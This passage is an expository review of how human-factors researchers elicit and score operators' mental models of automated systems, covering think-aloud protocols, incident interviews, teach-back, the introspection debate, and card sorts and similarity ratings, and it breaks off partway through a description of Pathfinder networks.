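# Measuring operators' mental models of automated systems

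## What an operator's mental model is, and what Klein and Hoffman said about measuring it

Airline pilots, control-room staff and other operators of automated systems spend much of their time watching the equipment run, and they step in when something goes wrong. How well they step in depends partly on what they understand about the equipment. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, call that understanding a mental model. They have tried to measure it with interviews, diagrams, questionnaires, tests and simulators, but relatively little of that work has questioned working operators directly.

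Suppose an operator in a chemical plant is watching an automatic controller that keeps the liquid in a tank at a set level by opening and closing an outlet valve. In automatic mode the controller moves the valve whenever the level drifts, but in manual mode the valve stays where it is until the operator moves it. Now the signal from the level sensor fails, the controller switches itself to manual, and a small label on the screen changes. An operator who believes that manual mode still corrects large drifts will turn to some other alarm, while one who knows that the valve has stopped moving will find another reading of the level and start adjusting the valve by hand.

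A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input. Here, a rising level opens the valve in automatic mode and has no effect in manual mode. If the first operator returns to find the tank overflowing, human factors researchers would call the event an automation surprise, meaning the system did something its operator did not expect.

*On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) describes a shift from manual control, where a person steers the process from moment to moment, to supervisory control, where the person monitors an automatically controlled system to detect, diagnose and compensate for failures. An operator is someone who does supervisory control as part of a job. People who use automation in a private car or at home are drivers or users, and evidence about them does not necessarily apply to operators.

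### Rouse and Morris's definition

Rouse and Morris reviewed the literature and found that the phrase "mental model" was often used but rarely defined explicitly. The definitions they did find varied a good deal in breadth. Veldhuyzen and Stassen, writing about manual control in 1977, included knowledge of the system, of the disturbances likely to act on it, and of the criteria and strategies for controlling it. Jens Rasmussen, who studied supervisory control, defined a mental model more narrowly, by its uses in predicting events, finding their causes, and working out which action would bring about a change.

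Rouse and Morris worried that if a mental model is defined broadly, as everything a person needs to know, research on mental models can only conclude that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks." They instead defined mental models as the mechanisms by which people generate descriptions of a system's purpose and form, explanations of its functioning and observed states, and predictions of its future states. Each part of that definition suggests something to ask the operator at the tank.

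| What the person produces | Question | A correct answer about the tank controller |
|---|---|---|
| Description of purpose | Why does the system exist? | To stop the tank overflowing or running dry |
| Description of form | What does it look like? | A level sensor, a control unit and a motorised valve |
| Explanation of functioning | How does it operate? | In automatic mode it opens the valve further when the level rises |
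| Explanation of a state | What is it doing now? | It is in manual, because the sensor signal failed |
| Prediction | What will it do next? | The valve will stay where it is, even if the level climbs |

Asking people the last question about a described or displayed case is a prediction test. Of the five questions, this one is probably the most useful for predicting the operator's next action. A person can know what the tank controller is for and what it looks like, and still wrongly predict what the valve will do.

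Rouse and Morris conceded that their definition does not fully separate a mental model from knowledge in general, and they took this as a sign that the concept might have only marginal value. They also left open whether a person retrieves an answer or works it out. This matters for testing because two operators can pass the same test on sensor failure in different ways. One may have memorised the rule that a failed sensor freezes the valve, while the other derives it from the fact that the controller needs a level signal to act. Only the second has much basis for predicting what happens when the controller loses a different signal that the training never covered.

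### Situation awareness and trust

Situation awareness is one of two concepts that overlap with the mental model enough to cause trouble in measurement. It is knowledge of the current state of the system and its surroundings. An operator who has noticed the new label on the screen has situation awareness, at least of the mode. Knowing what the label means for the valve is part of the operator's mental model, which is lasting knowledge brought to the shift. The two influence each other. An operator uses a mental model to work out the present state from a few displayed numbers, and someone who does not know that the controller can switch modes by itself has little reason to look at the label.

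Trust is an attitude towards the system, and it doesn't always match how well an operator understands the system. An operator who has seen no failures in ten years may rely on the controller completely and have no idea how it works. Another may distrust it whenever the sensor is due for maintenance, because they understand it well. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a guide to evaluating AI systems that explain themselves to their users, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that good explanations help a user form a good mental model, which in turn supports appropriate trust and good performance. They measure trust and mental models with separate instruments. A questionnaire about how far operators rely on a controller therefore doesn't measure how well they understand it.

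### The system, its design and two kinds of model

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman drew distinctions that help to keep track of what a study has measured. The target system is $t$. Designers, engineers and teachers produce a conceptual model of it, $C(t)$, which is the account in the manual or the training course. The user has a mental model of the system, $M(t)$, and the researcher studying the user builds a conceptualisation of that mental model, $C(M(t))$.

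Published studies contain only the last of these, a researcher's reconstruction of $M(t)$. Rouse and Morris compare making this reconstruction to estimating the variance of a variance. They add that a researcher's training shapes the result, so an engineer may assume operators think about a plant the way engineers do.

The gap between $t$ and $C(t)$ causes a more practical difficulty. Suppose the tank controller's manual describes the valve as freezing in place when the sensor fails, but a technician has since changed the settings so that the valve closes. If an experienced operator correctly predicts that it will close, a study that scores answers against the manual would count that answer as wrong and give a higher score to someone who knows only the manual.

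A system's designers may not describe it accurately either. *A Tale of Two Models* (Scully-Allison, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studied ten people who built or used a software library for analysing how programs run on supercomputers, all of whom had worked on the project for at least a year. The library organises its data into a tree of function calls and three linked tables. The researchers asked participants to describe the data, rank its parts, sketch it and explain how they would carry out typical analyses. The participants' accounts differed from one another and from the library's actual structure, even among team members who had designed that structure. Some left out whole components. The participants were data workers and the library is not an automated system, so the study does not show how well operators understand automation. It does show that a designer's memory of a design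 can differ from the design itself, which matters to anyone who plans to use an expert as the standard of correctness.

### Eliciting, representing and comparing

Measuring a mental model involves eliciting it, representing it and comparing it with something. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express or reveal what the model contains. Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen such procedures, from thinking aloud to drawing diagrams. Elicitation produces a recording, a sketch or a set of answers.

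The researcher then has to put that material into a form that allows comparison, and the chosen form can leave out what matters. Rouse and Morris cite a study by Falzon of air traffic controllers who thought about their task in terms of the separations between aircraft, not their positions as an outsider might have expected. A coding scheme that recorded each aircraft's position but not the separations would have made the controllers' knowledge of their airspace look vague.

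For the comparison, the researcher needs a reference model, which is a description of the system taken from its design or from experts. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a car's cruise control. An expert explains in three sentences that the control unit senses the rotation of the drive shaft from a magnet and calculates the car's speed, drives a motor connected to the accelerator linkage, and adjusts the engine speed until it is disengaged. Hoffman and colleagues break this explanation down into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, such as "control unit calculates car speed". The researcher breaks down the user's explanation in the same way and calculates the percentage of elements that the two share. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this percentage could indicate how complete the user's mental model is.

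A percentage needs a denominator, and their description leaves room for two. Let $U$ be the set of propositions in the user's explanation and $E$ the set in the expert's. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|U \cap E|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|U \cap E|}{|E|}.$$

A driver who gives three propositions, two of which match the expert's six, scores 67 per cent on accuracy and 33 per cent on coverage. A driver who gives only one proposition, which is correct, scores 100 per cent on accuracy and 17 per cent on coverage. Only coverage measures completeness, so a figure for "agreement with the expert" is of little use to readers unless the study states which ratio it used.

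Both ratios also weight every proposition equally and exclude anything the expert left out. The cruise-control explanation doesn't mention what disengages the system, so a driver could reproduce all six propositions, including the one about the magnet, without knowing that the brake pedal switches the control off. For someone who supervises automation, knowing about that change of mode matters more than knowing about the magnet.

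### Direct and indirect evidence

Evidence of what people understand is direct when a researcher asks them about it or tests them on it, and indirect when the researcher infers it from things such as their actions, eye movements, errors or accidents.

In the tank example, the plant's log shows that the controller switched to manual and that the operator left the valve alone for ten minutes. The operator may have misunderstood manual mode, missed the label, which would be a failure of situation awareness, or understood everything and judged another alarm more urgent. The log is consistent with all three explanations. Asking the operator what the controller does in manual mode at least distinguishes the first from the other two.

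Published experiments have the same ambiguity. Rouse and Morris cite a 1982 study by Kessel and Wickens, in which some participants trained by controlling a system by hand and others by monitoring it under automatic control. Afterwards, everyone monitored. The participants with manual training did clearly better, even though they no longer had the feel of the control stick. Kessel and Wickens concluded that the two groups had formed different mental models, which drew on different cues. That conclusion is reasonable, but the effect of training on performance is solid evidence for course designers and weaker evidence about mental models, because perception and the execution of responses also affect monitoring scores, and participants in such a design don't have to state what they believe about the system.

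People can also perform well without understanding a system well. Hoffman and colleagues cite 1984 work by Berry and Broadbent in which people performed well on a simulated industrial process while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. If that can happen in a laboratory task, a clean safety record does not prove that control room operators understand their plant.

Some studies mix the two kinds of evidence. Rouse and Morris describe experiments by Rouse, by van Bussel and by van Heusden in which people predicted the future states of a system from what a display showed. The researchers then used regression or time-series methods to find the rule that best linked the display to the predictions. The predictions are direct answers to a question, but the rule is inferred from them, and participants might not have recognised it as their own. In all three cases the rule departed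 systematically from the true model of the system, so the method can detect consistent errors in people's understanding.

Direct evidence has weaknesses too, most obviously that people sometimes don't do what they said they would.

### Klein and Hoffman's 2008 chapter

The difficulty of getting direct evidence has become associated with Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions at work, and Robert Hoffman, who studies expertise. Their chapter "Macrocognition, Mental Models, and Cognitive Task Analysis Methodology" is on pages 57 to 80 of *Naturalistic Decision Making and Macrocognition*. Klein's *Publications 2004-2016* lists the collection's editors as Schraagen, Militello, Ormerod and Lipshitz. Macrocognition is thinking as it happens in real work, where people have to notice problems, make sense of them and plan under pressure. Cognitive task analysis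 is a family of methods for studying it. MITRE, a US research organisation, contrasts these methods, which aim to capture the mental activity behind an action such as turning a dial, with behavioural task analysis, which records what an observer can see.

The first of three things later authors attribute to the chapter is a definition. In a 2018 guide, Hoffman and colleagues credit it with defining mental models as representations or expressions of how a person understands an event, a process or a system. Klein and Hoffman both co-wrote the guide, so the attribution is about as reliable as a second-hand one can be. The wording is looser than Rouse and Morris's. An operator's sketch of the tank controller is itself a mental model if "expressions" of understanding count, but it is only evidence, and possibly poor evidence, if the mental model is the understanding behind the sketch. The 2018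 guide uses both senses within a few lines.

Hoffman and colleagues also cite the chapter, along with several other works, for the claim that diagrams can significantly help people understand dynamic and complex systems.

According to Scully-Allison and colleagues, Klein and Hoffman called eliciting mental models a "difficult, elusive, slippery task" but argued that it was still worthwhile to explore and evaluate best practices for describing them. Scully-Allison and colleagues mention this in passing, as background to their own choice of interviews and sketches, and do not relate the argument behind it. The phrase is a judgement about how hard the task is, and it does not show how many studies of working operators existed in 2008.

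Hoffman and colleagues defend elicitation more fully in their 2018 guide. They accept that people may not be able to tell a researcher everything they understand, and may not tell it well. But they hold that people can describe the concepts and principles involved if the researcher guides their reflection, for instance with prepared questions straight after a task. They also point to studies in which different elicitation methods produced similar results. Their defence relies heavily on this agreement, which psychologists call convergent validity, because nobody can check a reconstructed mental model against the original. They caution that performance on one elicitation task may not match performance on another, and they recommend using more than one.

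Klein has since changed his own definition of a mental model. ShadowBox's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, from a training company that works with Klein, describes a project, sponsored by the Center for Operator Performance, on the mental models of petrochemical panel operators, who run their plants from control-room screens. Klein and his colleagues started with the idea that a mental model is someone's understanding of how something works, and a field study with eight operators led them to add how it fails. Eight people in one industry are too few to show how well operators in general understand their plants, but the revision changes what a measurement should cover. Under the old definition, it was enough for an operator to explain exactly how automatic mode holds the level in a tank. Under the new one, the operator also needs to know things like what the valve does when the sensor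 signal drops out.

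## Interviews, thinking aloud and explaining the system back

The most obvious way to find out what operators understand is to have them think aloud while they work, talk through a past incident, comment on a recording of themselves, or explain the system to someone else. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how far to trust what people say in these situations. The reliability of their reports depends largely on what the researcher asks and when.

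### Thinking aloud during a task

In the think-aloud method, a researcher asks people to say whatever they are thinking while they do a task, records them, and analyses the transcript phrase by phrase. Bainbridge (1974) used it in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* to study how controllers shared out electricity among five furnaces at a steelworks. The electricity board allowed the works a fixed amount of power in each half-hour and charged severe penalties for going over it, but using less meant making less steel. Each furnace went through its own cycle of about five hours, drawing a lot of power at some stages and none at others. A controller who saw that power use was high didn't always have to cut anything, because a furnace might be about to finish a high-power stage and bring the total back down.

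Experienced operators and university students both did the task on a computer simulation. Their control behaviour differed little. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, so Bainbridge could learn little from the computer's log about how they made their decisions, and she asked them to think aloud.

Bainbridge sorted the phrases in the transcripts into eleven types, such as the present rate of power use, a furnace's current stage, a prediction of its next stage, or the choice of an action. She then grouped neighbouring phrases about the same thing into blocks and drew the routine in each block as a flow diagram, adding any step the speaker must have taken to be able to say what came next. About a dozen of these routines accounted for most of the phrases. The controllers said very little about their overall strategy, so she inferred it by listing every switch from one routine to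 another and looking, by trial and error, for the smallest set of variables that would explain the switches.

She found two main activities. While power use was within limits, experienced controllers reviewed the furnaces, noted which would change stage next, and predicted the effect on total power use. When power use went outside the limits, they checked whether a coming change of stage would correct the error by itself, and only then chose a furnace to adjust. Beginners reacted to errors that had already appeared and were slow to take future events into account. They also reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced controllers grouped the ones at the same stage.

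The protocols also explained some mistakes. Suppose a controller predicts that power will need cutting when one furnace changes stage. Another furnace then changes stage first and makes the cut unnecessary, but the controller hasn't updated the prediction and cuts the power anyway. The transcript shows that the controller understands the furnaces well enough but is working from an out-of-date forecast. Someone reading only the log might conclude that the controller doesn't understand the furnaces. Bainbridge argues that protocols can be the only way to explain actions like this.

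Her method has limits as a measure of mental models. Most of her phrase types concern what the furnaces are doing now or will do next, which is closer to situation awareness than to lasting knowledge. Operators express lasting knowledge only when events prompt them to. For example, if no sensor fails during a session, an operator has no reason to mention what the system does when one fails. Her evidence for the controllers' strategy is indirect, since she inferred it from the order of their remarks, and the flow diagram she published of it comes from one person, a melting-shop manager. The controllers also set the furnaces' power supply themselves, so the transcripts concern their understanding of an industrial process, not of automation that can change mode without a command.

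### Going back over an incident

Operators can't always talk while they work, and the incidents that would reveal most about their understanding are rare. The critical decision method deals with both problems by asking operators to recall past incidents. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, describes it as a set of questions about a non-routine incident, which the researcher and the participant go through in several sweeps.

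Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives a template for a shortened interview. The researcher first asks for the whole story of a recent problem, including the participant's goals and what they did step by step. The researcher builds a timeline from this account, and the participant then corrects it and fills in any gaps. Finally, the researcher goes through the timeline one entry at a time with prepared questions, such as what information the participant needed and where it came from. The researcher also asks whether the participant imagined the important causes at work or had a mental picture of the situation, and whether they could draw it.

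In the first pass, the operator whose tank overflowed might say only "the level alarm went and I was busy with something else". The timeline would show that the sensor failed several minutes earlier and that the change to manual came straight after. In the last pass, the researcher could stop at that change and ask what the operator knew at that point and expected the valve to do. That question is about the operator's mental model, and it would probably never have come up in a general conversation about the job.

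Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, list the method's usual products as an inventory of the cues a person relied on, a chart of how their assessment of the situation changed, and a classification of their decision strategies. They had used it with commanders at urban fires and wildfires. They also consider a person's mental model of the domain, including the effects of changing different variables, worth eliciting. But the method wasn't designed mainly to describe equipment, so a researcher who wants to know about the controller has to add questions about it.

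Klein and MacGregor also argue that unusual incidents are worth studying because most trained people can handle routine problems, and expertise often shows only in the rare ones. The same is likely to be true of operators and automation, since an operator can run a system normally for years while understanding very little about what happens in a failure. But operators remember different incidents. If one describes a failed sensor and another describes a stuck valve, a researcher can't easily rank their understanding, and an operator who has never had a serious failure has none to describe.

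Interviews also depend on who agrees to take part. Klein and MacGregor warn that the most senior people may be too busy, and that less verbal experts may avoid a process they find uncomfortable even when they are the best qualified. Interviews can therefore overrepresent people who are good at talking about their work.

Interviews are better than most methods at finding knowledge that nobody has written down. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would clear by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor wasn't visible by ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would contain that rule, so a researcher who had built a reference model from those procedures could not have given her credit for it.

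In cued retrospection, operators recall events with the help of a recording rather than from memory alone. The operator works through a task, perhaps in a simulator, while the researcher records the screen and the controls. Soon afterwards, the researcher plays the recording back, stops it at chosen points, and asks what the operator was thinking at each one.

Experiments on learning suggest that cues can strongly affect what people report about their thinking. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) compares several studies in which people who had already learned to link A with B, and B with C, were quicker to learn to link A with C. When Bugelski and Scharlock (1952) questioned their participants informally, none described using B to connect A and C. Dean and Martin (1966) showed participants each item again and asked exactly what had come to mind when they saw it, then showed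 them the whole list and asked how they had learned it. A majority reported using at least one such link. The experiments differed in other ways too, but Ericsson and Simon think the questioning was the most obvious difference.

One weakness of a replay is that it shows operators things they may have missed. Someone who overlooked the label on the tank display will see it on the recording, and may then sincerely believe they noticed it at the time.

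### Explaining the system back

In teach-back, the person explains the system to the researcher, who acts as the learner. In *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a workshop on how to study people's understanding of AI systems, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) group teach-back with thinking aloud as methods led by the participant. In an interview, by contrast, the researcher directs the discussion by asking questions.

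A teach-back session about the tank might begin with the operator explaining the level controller as if to a new colleague. The researcher rephrases the explanation, and the operator corrects it until they accept the researcher's version. The researcher can then score the statements in that version against a reference model. Unlike the critical decision method, teach-back doesn't need an incident, and every operator explains the same equipment, so their answers are easier to compare.

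An explanation is also harder to fake than a claim to understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate their understanding of devices. An operator who rates their knowledge of the controller as excellent may be able to say that "it keeps the level steady" but not how. A researcher who collected only the rating would miss this gap.

Asking operators to act as teachers has problems too. People tend to teach the official version. An operator explaining the controller to a beginner may leave out the trick everyone on the shift uses when the valve sticks, because it breaks a rule or seems too advanced. And reciting the training course fluently doesn't prove that an operator would use any of it during a failure.

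### Can people report their own thinking?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes, such as judging and solving problems. Much of their evidence came from social psychology, including a 1969 study by Zimbardo and colleagues in which participants took a series of painful electric shocks during a learning task and were then asked to repeat it. Some were given a good reason, that the research was very important, and others were told little more than that the experimenter was curious. Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and showed weaker bodily reactions to the shocks. The researchers thought these participants had justified taking the shocks to themselves by deciding that they weren't so painful. Yet when asked, they did not report significantly less pain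 than the others.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1970 study by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion, apparently unaware that it had changed.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain why they did something, they often work out what would plausibly cause such behaviour and report that, instead of recalling what went on in their minds. Their answer will be right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If this is correct, an operator who says "I left the valve alone because the other alarm was more urgent" may be giving the reason any sensible colleague would guess, and may believe it, even if the real reason is that they never saw the label.

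Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the experiments but thought the conclusion far too broad. They based their reply on a simple model of memory, in which people briefly hold whatever they are paying attention to in short-term memory and can report it while it is there. At what they call Level 1, the person only has to say aloud thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, the person has to put something non-verbal, such as an image, into words. At Level 3, the instructions require extra work, such as picking out one kind of thought or inferring a reason. Ericsson and Simon hold that speaking changes the thinking itself only when people must report something they would not otherwise have attended to.

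According to this model, many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed could hardly have produced accurate reports. Some questions included so much background that participants could answer without remembering anything. For example, an experimenter told participants they had taken more shock than average and asked why. Other questions were about things that had never been in memory, such as how a person would have behaved under different conditions. In most of the experiments, the question came too late for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory.

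Ericsson and Simon also looked for cases where people's words conflicted with their behaviour while they were still doing the task. They found one. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct placement, people put about 72 per cent of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or nearly equivalent rule on only 48.4 per cent of the trials. It looked as though they knew more than they could express. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out in 1963 that a person who doesn't know the answer still has an even chance of picking the right pile. If $k$ is the share of trials on which people really knew the answer and $p$ the share they got right, then

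$$p = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p - 1 = 2(0.718) - 1 = 0.436.$$

People therefore knew the answer on about 44 per cent of the trials, which is close to the 48 per cent on which they stated a good rule. Dulany and O'Connell compared what people said with what they then did, and found that people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

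That figure is impressive, but it comes from a simple task in which people stated a rule and acted on it seconds later. An operator might explain manual mode in an interview in March and not face a sensor failure until October. Ericsson and Simon's argument gives little assurance that the explanation will guide what the operator does then.

The two papers agree on more than their reputation suggests. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes the debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. But Ericsson and Simon point out that Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Both sides distrust explanations that people put together afterwards. They disagree about how much of the thinking itself a person can report at the time.

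For someone studying operators, the dispute mostly comes down to choosing the right question. The table applies it to the tank.

| Question to the operator | What the answer draws on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Say what you are thinking" (during the task) | What the operator is attending to now | Silence when the operator is busy |
| "What were you thinking just then?" (moments later) | A fresh memory | Some thoughts have already gone |
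| "Why did you leave the valve alone?" (after the shift) | Memory, or a guess at a plausible reason | A sincere but false explanation |
| "How do you usually deal with sensor failures?" | A summary of many occasions | A tidy account of what operators ought to do |
| "What does the controller do in manual mode?" | Knowledge of the system | The operator may not use that knowledge at work |

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence applies mainly to the third and fourth questions, and much less to the last, which asks about the controller rather than the operator's mind. An operator who says that the valve keeps correcting the level in manual mode is wrong about the equipment, and the researcher can establish this without knowing how accurate introspection is. Most of what Rouse and Morris included in a mental model consists of beliefs about a system, which a researcher can ask about directly.

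Most of Nisbett and Wilson's examples don't apply to what Bainbridge's controllers said about the furnaces and their predictions, because she recorded their thoughts as they had them and did not depend on asking for reasons. She conceded that a protocol is neither complete nor necessarily reliable, but said that the analysis has to assume that people put their thoughts into words without distortion. Ericsson and Simon instead treat what people say as behaviour to be explained, like eye movements, and do not assume that it describes the underlying thought accurately.

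Ericsson and Simon also admit that think-aloud protocols have gaps. People tend to say less, or stop talking, when a task becomes demanding. Automation surprises are demanding, so an operator may go quiet just when their understanding is being tested. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who said that a protocol is relatively reliable "only for what it positively contains". An operator's failure to mention a change to manual control therefore doesn't show that they missed it.

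### Skill that people cannot put into words

Berry and Broadbent found in 1984 that how well people control a simulated process may not match how well they understand it. This raises a harder problem, which affects even the best question in the table. If people can run a process without being able to describe it, a researcher who only asks for descriptions will underrate them, and may also overrate people who describe the process well but can't run it.

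Psychologists had found similar results in simpler tasks. In experiments published in 1932, Smoke taught people to recognise examples of a concept and then asked them to define it. Between 20 and 25 per cent of the definitions given by successful participants were faulty, usually because they were too broad. Ericsson and Simon suggest that some of these participants didn't know the right rule, as opposed to knowing it and being unable to express it. They may have memorised examples or relied on a feature that usually accompanied the right answer. If so, they reported what they knew well enough, but it differed from what the experimenter had in mind.

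An operator could likewise do the job by adjusting the valve by hand whenever the label changes, without knowing that the controller has switched modes. A vague answer from that operator to a question about manual mode would accurately reflect a limited mental model.

A study by Wilson in the 1970s, which Ericsson and Simon also describe, tested whether people know more than they report. Participants learned a concept, wrote down their rule, and sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again using only what they had written, and people who had never seen the experiment sorted them using the same descriptions. The participants' second sort matched these strangers' sorts better than it matched their own first sort, so they had evidently known something in the first session that they left out of their descriptions. The loss was modest, since all the sorts agreed closely,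 and a second experiment found it mainly in rules that people wrote down partway through learning.

Practice can also reduce how much people report. When Dean and Martin gave one group ten extra trials after its members had already learned the pairs, significantly fewer of them reported using a linking item. Ericsson and Simon explain that a practised skill leaves fewer intermediate steps in short-term memory, so there is less to report. This is a problem for think-aloud studies of operators, because the most experienced may have the least to say about how they do routine work. It is a smaller problem for questions about the equipment, because a veteran who no longer notices the steps in diagnosing a failed sensor may still know what the controller does when one fails.

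### What operators have told researchers

Researchers questioned people in control rooms well before Klein and Hoffman's 2008 chapter. Umbers (1976) began his doctoral thesis on control skills with a preliminary field study of engineers who controlled a gas grid, relying mainly on observation and the engineers' own reports.

Duncan and Praetorius (1987) tried to turn what process operators said into rules for diagnosing faults. They name three obstacles: putting expert knowledge into words distorts it, producing it one item at a time also distorts it, and the expert has to put in a lot of effort. They suggest testing the rules by using them to train people. If the trainees get better at finding faults, the rules are useful. Most interview studies can't offer that much evidence, although a rule can help a beginner without being the one the expert uses.

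In another paper, Praetorius and Duncan take a relaxed view of the dispute over verbal reports. They argue that people in everyday life know that answers about actions and knowledge can be wrong, and cope by asking again in different ways. A researcher who gets a vague answer from the tank operator about manual mode and then asks about a specific case is doing much the same.

The field study of eight petrochemical panel operators is more directly about mental models. It led Klein and his colleagues to define a mental model in four parts: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds, and confusions. ShadowBox calls this definition the Mental Model Matrix.

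ShadowBox's short announcement doesn't define the last two, but both could occur at the tank. A workaround might be switching the controller to manual before a technician touches the sensor, so that a false reading can't open the valve. A confusion might be not knowing whether the controller goes back to automatic by itself when the signal returns. A researcher who asked only how the system works would probably hear about neither. Hoffman's interview guide includes a question that might bring out both, about times when people had to rely on experience to avoid being misled by their equipment or data.

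The usual way of scoring also handles confusions poorly. Suppose automatic mode doesn't come back by itself, and one operator admits to not knowing whether it does, while another is sure that it does. A coverage score treats them the same because neither has stated the correct proposition, even though the first will probably look at the display and the second may walk away. If the matrix is right to include what people are unsure of, a measure of mental models should record doubt separately from error.

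The study tells us little about how well panel operators understand their plants, because the announcement gives neither the questions nor the answers and doesn't say how many of the eight described a workaround. Klein's 2020 list of tools includes an unpublished final report on mental models that Borders, Klein and Besuijen wrote for the field study's sponsor, an industry group called the Center for Operator Performance. The report is probably part of the same line of work. It concerns a guide for reviewing an operator's performance afterwards, intended to help plant operators build richer mental models. It may be the fuller record of the study, but it has stayed with the sponsor.

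Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, analysed transcripts of conversations between operators restoring a power grid in a realistic simulator, rather than questioning the operators. They worked partly at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They aimed to improve training and the testing of new tools after the 2003 blackout, when failures spread across the North American grid.

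The analysis uses Klein's account of expert decision-making, in which experienced people recognise a situation, think of one workable action, and imagine carrying it out before committing to it. Greitzer and Podmore coded the transcripts for the cues operators noticed, the story they built from them, and the actions they took. They report that this let them assess the operators' situation awareness at each point in the scenario and identify the mental models the operators were using. An appendix describes these models. One is the Ferranti rise, in which the voltage at the open end of a long power line climbs above the voltage at the supply end. Others are rules of thumb and everyday analogies, such as a tent held up by a pole and a blimp to represent rising voltage.

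Grid operators already talk to each other as part of the job, so studying their conversations, unlike asking them to think aloud, adds no extra task that might change how they work. But people don't tell colleagues what they both already know, and that includes much of a mental model. An operator who warns a colleague about high voltage at the far end of a line may understand the Ferranti rise, or may only remember that the procedure calls for a warning. The researcher has to choose between these interpretations, so conversation is indirect evidence of a mental model even though it records the operator's own words.

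The study has two further weaknesses as a measure of what operators know. First, its appendices describe the text it analyses as a "scenario script", and if the script supplied any of the operators' lines, those lines reflect what its writer understood. Second, Greitzer and Podmore did not intend their method to judge accuracy. They say it looks at how people build a plausible story of events, not "an accurate mental model of an external world". A trainer could use the method to see which ideas come up during a restoration, but would still have to question operators to find out whether they have those ideas right.

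### Interviews about AI agents

Interviews are also common in recent research on AI systems. Sanchez and colleagues cite two examples of studies that use interviews or open-ended written questions. Brachman and colleagues (2025) studied what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, which can take actions as well as answer. Petridis and colleagues (2026) studied how people communicate long-horizon work, which takes many steps over a long period, to other people and to AI. Both studies concern users of AI systems rather than operators, but a user who hands over a long task and checks on it later faces part of the same problem as an operator.

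Sanchez and colleagues expect AI agents to make mental models harder to elicit, because the systems are opaque, adapt, and increasingly act on people's behalf across files, applications and the web. A correct description of what an agent does may therefore go out of date, and the user has watched only part of its work. They give the example of a programmer who believes a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software which files to leave out. If the belief is wrong, the programmer may send confidential data to an outside company. Thinking aloud would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because someone who is sure the files are safe has no reason to think about them. An interviewer would find it quickly by asking which files the agent can read, but would first have to know to ask about this.

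## Diagrams, card sorts and similarity ratings

Interviews produce long transcripts, and two operators who understand a system equally well may describe it in quite different words. Diagrams, card sorts and similarity ratings make operators easier to compare, because everyone can work with the same set of concepts and the researcher can turn the results into numbers. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of research on how teammates understand their task and each other, groups these techniques as conceptual methods and calls them the most common way of eliciting mental models.

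### Collecting maps, sorts and ratings

To make a concept map, an operator writes concepts in boxes, joins some of them with arrows, and labels each arrow with a relation. Two boxes and the arrow between them make a proposition, such as "loss of sensor signal switches the controller to manual mode", which the researcher can check against the system's design. Shute and Zapata-Rivera (2008) class concept maps as external representations, which they distinguish from mental models. An operator may draw a sparse map simply because they dislike drawing.

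Researchers either supply the concepts or let the operator choose them. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, treat this as the key difference between methods of eliciting mental models. Supplied concepts make maps comparable, but an operator who sees a box marked "loss of sensor signal" learns that the researcher thinks signal loss matters. The boxes may also omit something an operator knows, such as that the valve sticks in cold weather. The 2022 review notes more generally that a question can draw attention to something the person had never considered, and that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about.

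In a card sort, the operator gets a stack of cards, each naming one concept, and puts those that belong together in the same pile. For every pair of cards, the researcher records a 1 if they share a pile and a 0 if they don't, and can then correlate one operator's table of ones and zeros with another's, or with an expert's. Sorting is quick, but each card can go in only one pile. At the tank, the sensor signal belongs with automatic mode, which uses it, and with manual mode, which starts when the signal is lost. An operator who puts all three cards together to show this also records that the two modes belong together, even if they didn't mean to.

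Pairwise similarity ratings avoid that problem. The operator rates how closely related each pair of concepts is, so the sensor signal can be close to both modes while the modes stay far apart. But the ratings take time, because $n$ concepts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Rating 20 concepts takes 190 ratings, and 40 concepts take 780. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus note that card sorts and pairwise ratings are least feasible in settings like disaster response, military and medical work, where researchers think mental models matter a good deal.

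### How Pathfinder turns ratings into links

A table of 190 ratings is hard to read, so researchers simplify it. Some methods plot the concepts as points in a space, with related ones near each other, and others group them into clusters. Pathfinder (Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt, 1989) produces a network. It treats the ratings as distances, so a small number means a close relation. It keeps the direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter.

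The result depends on how one measures the length of a route. If the links along it have distances $d_1, \dots, d_k$, then

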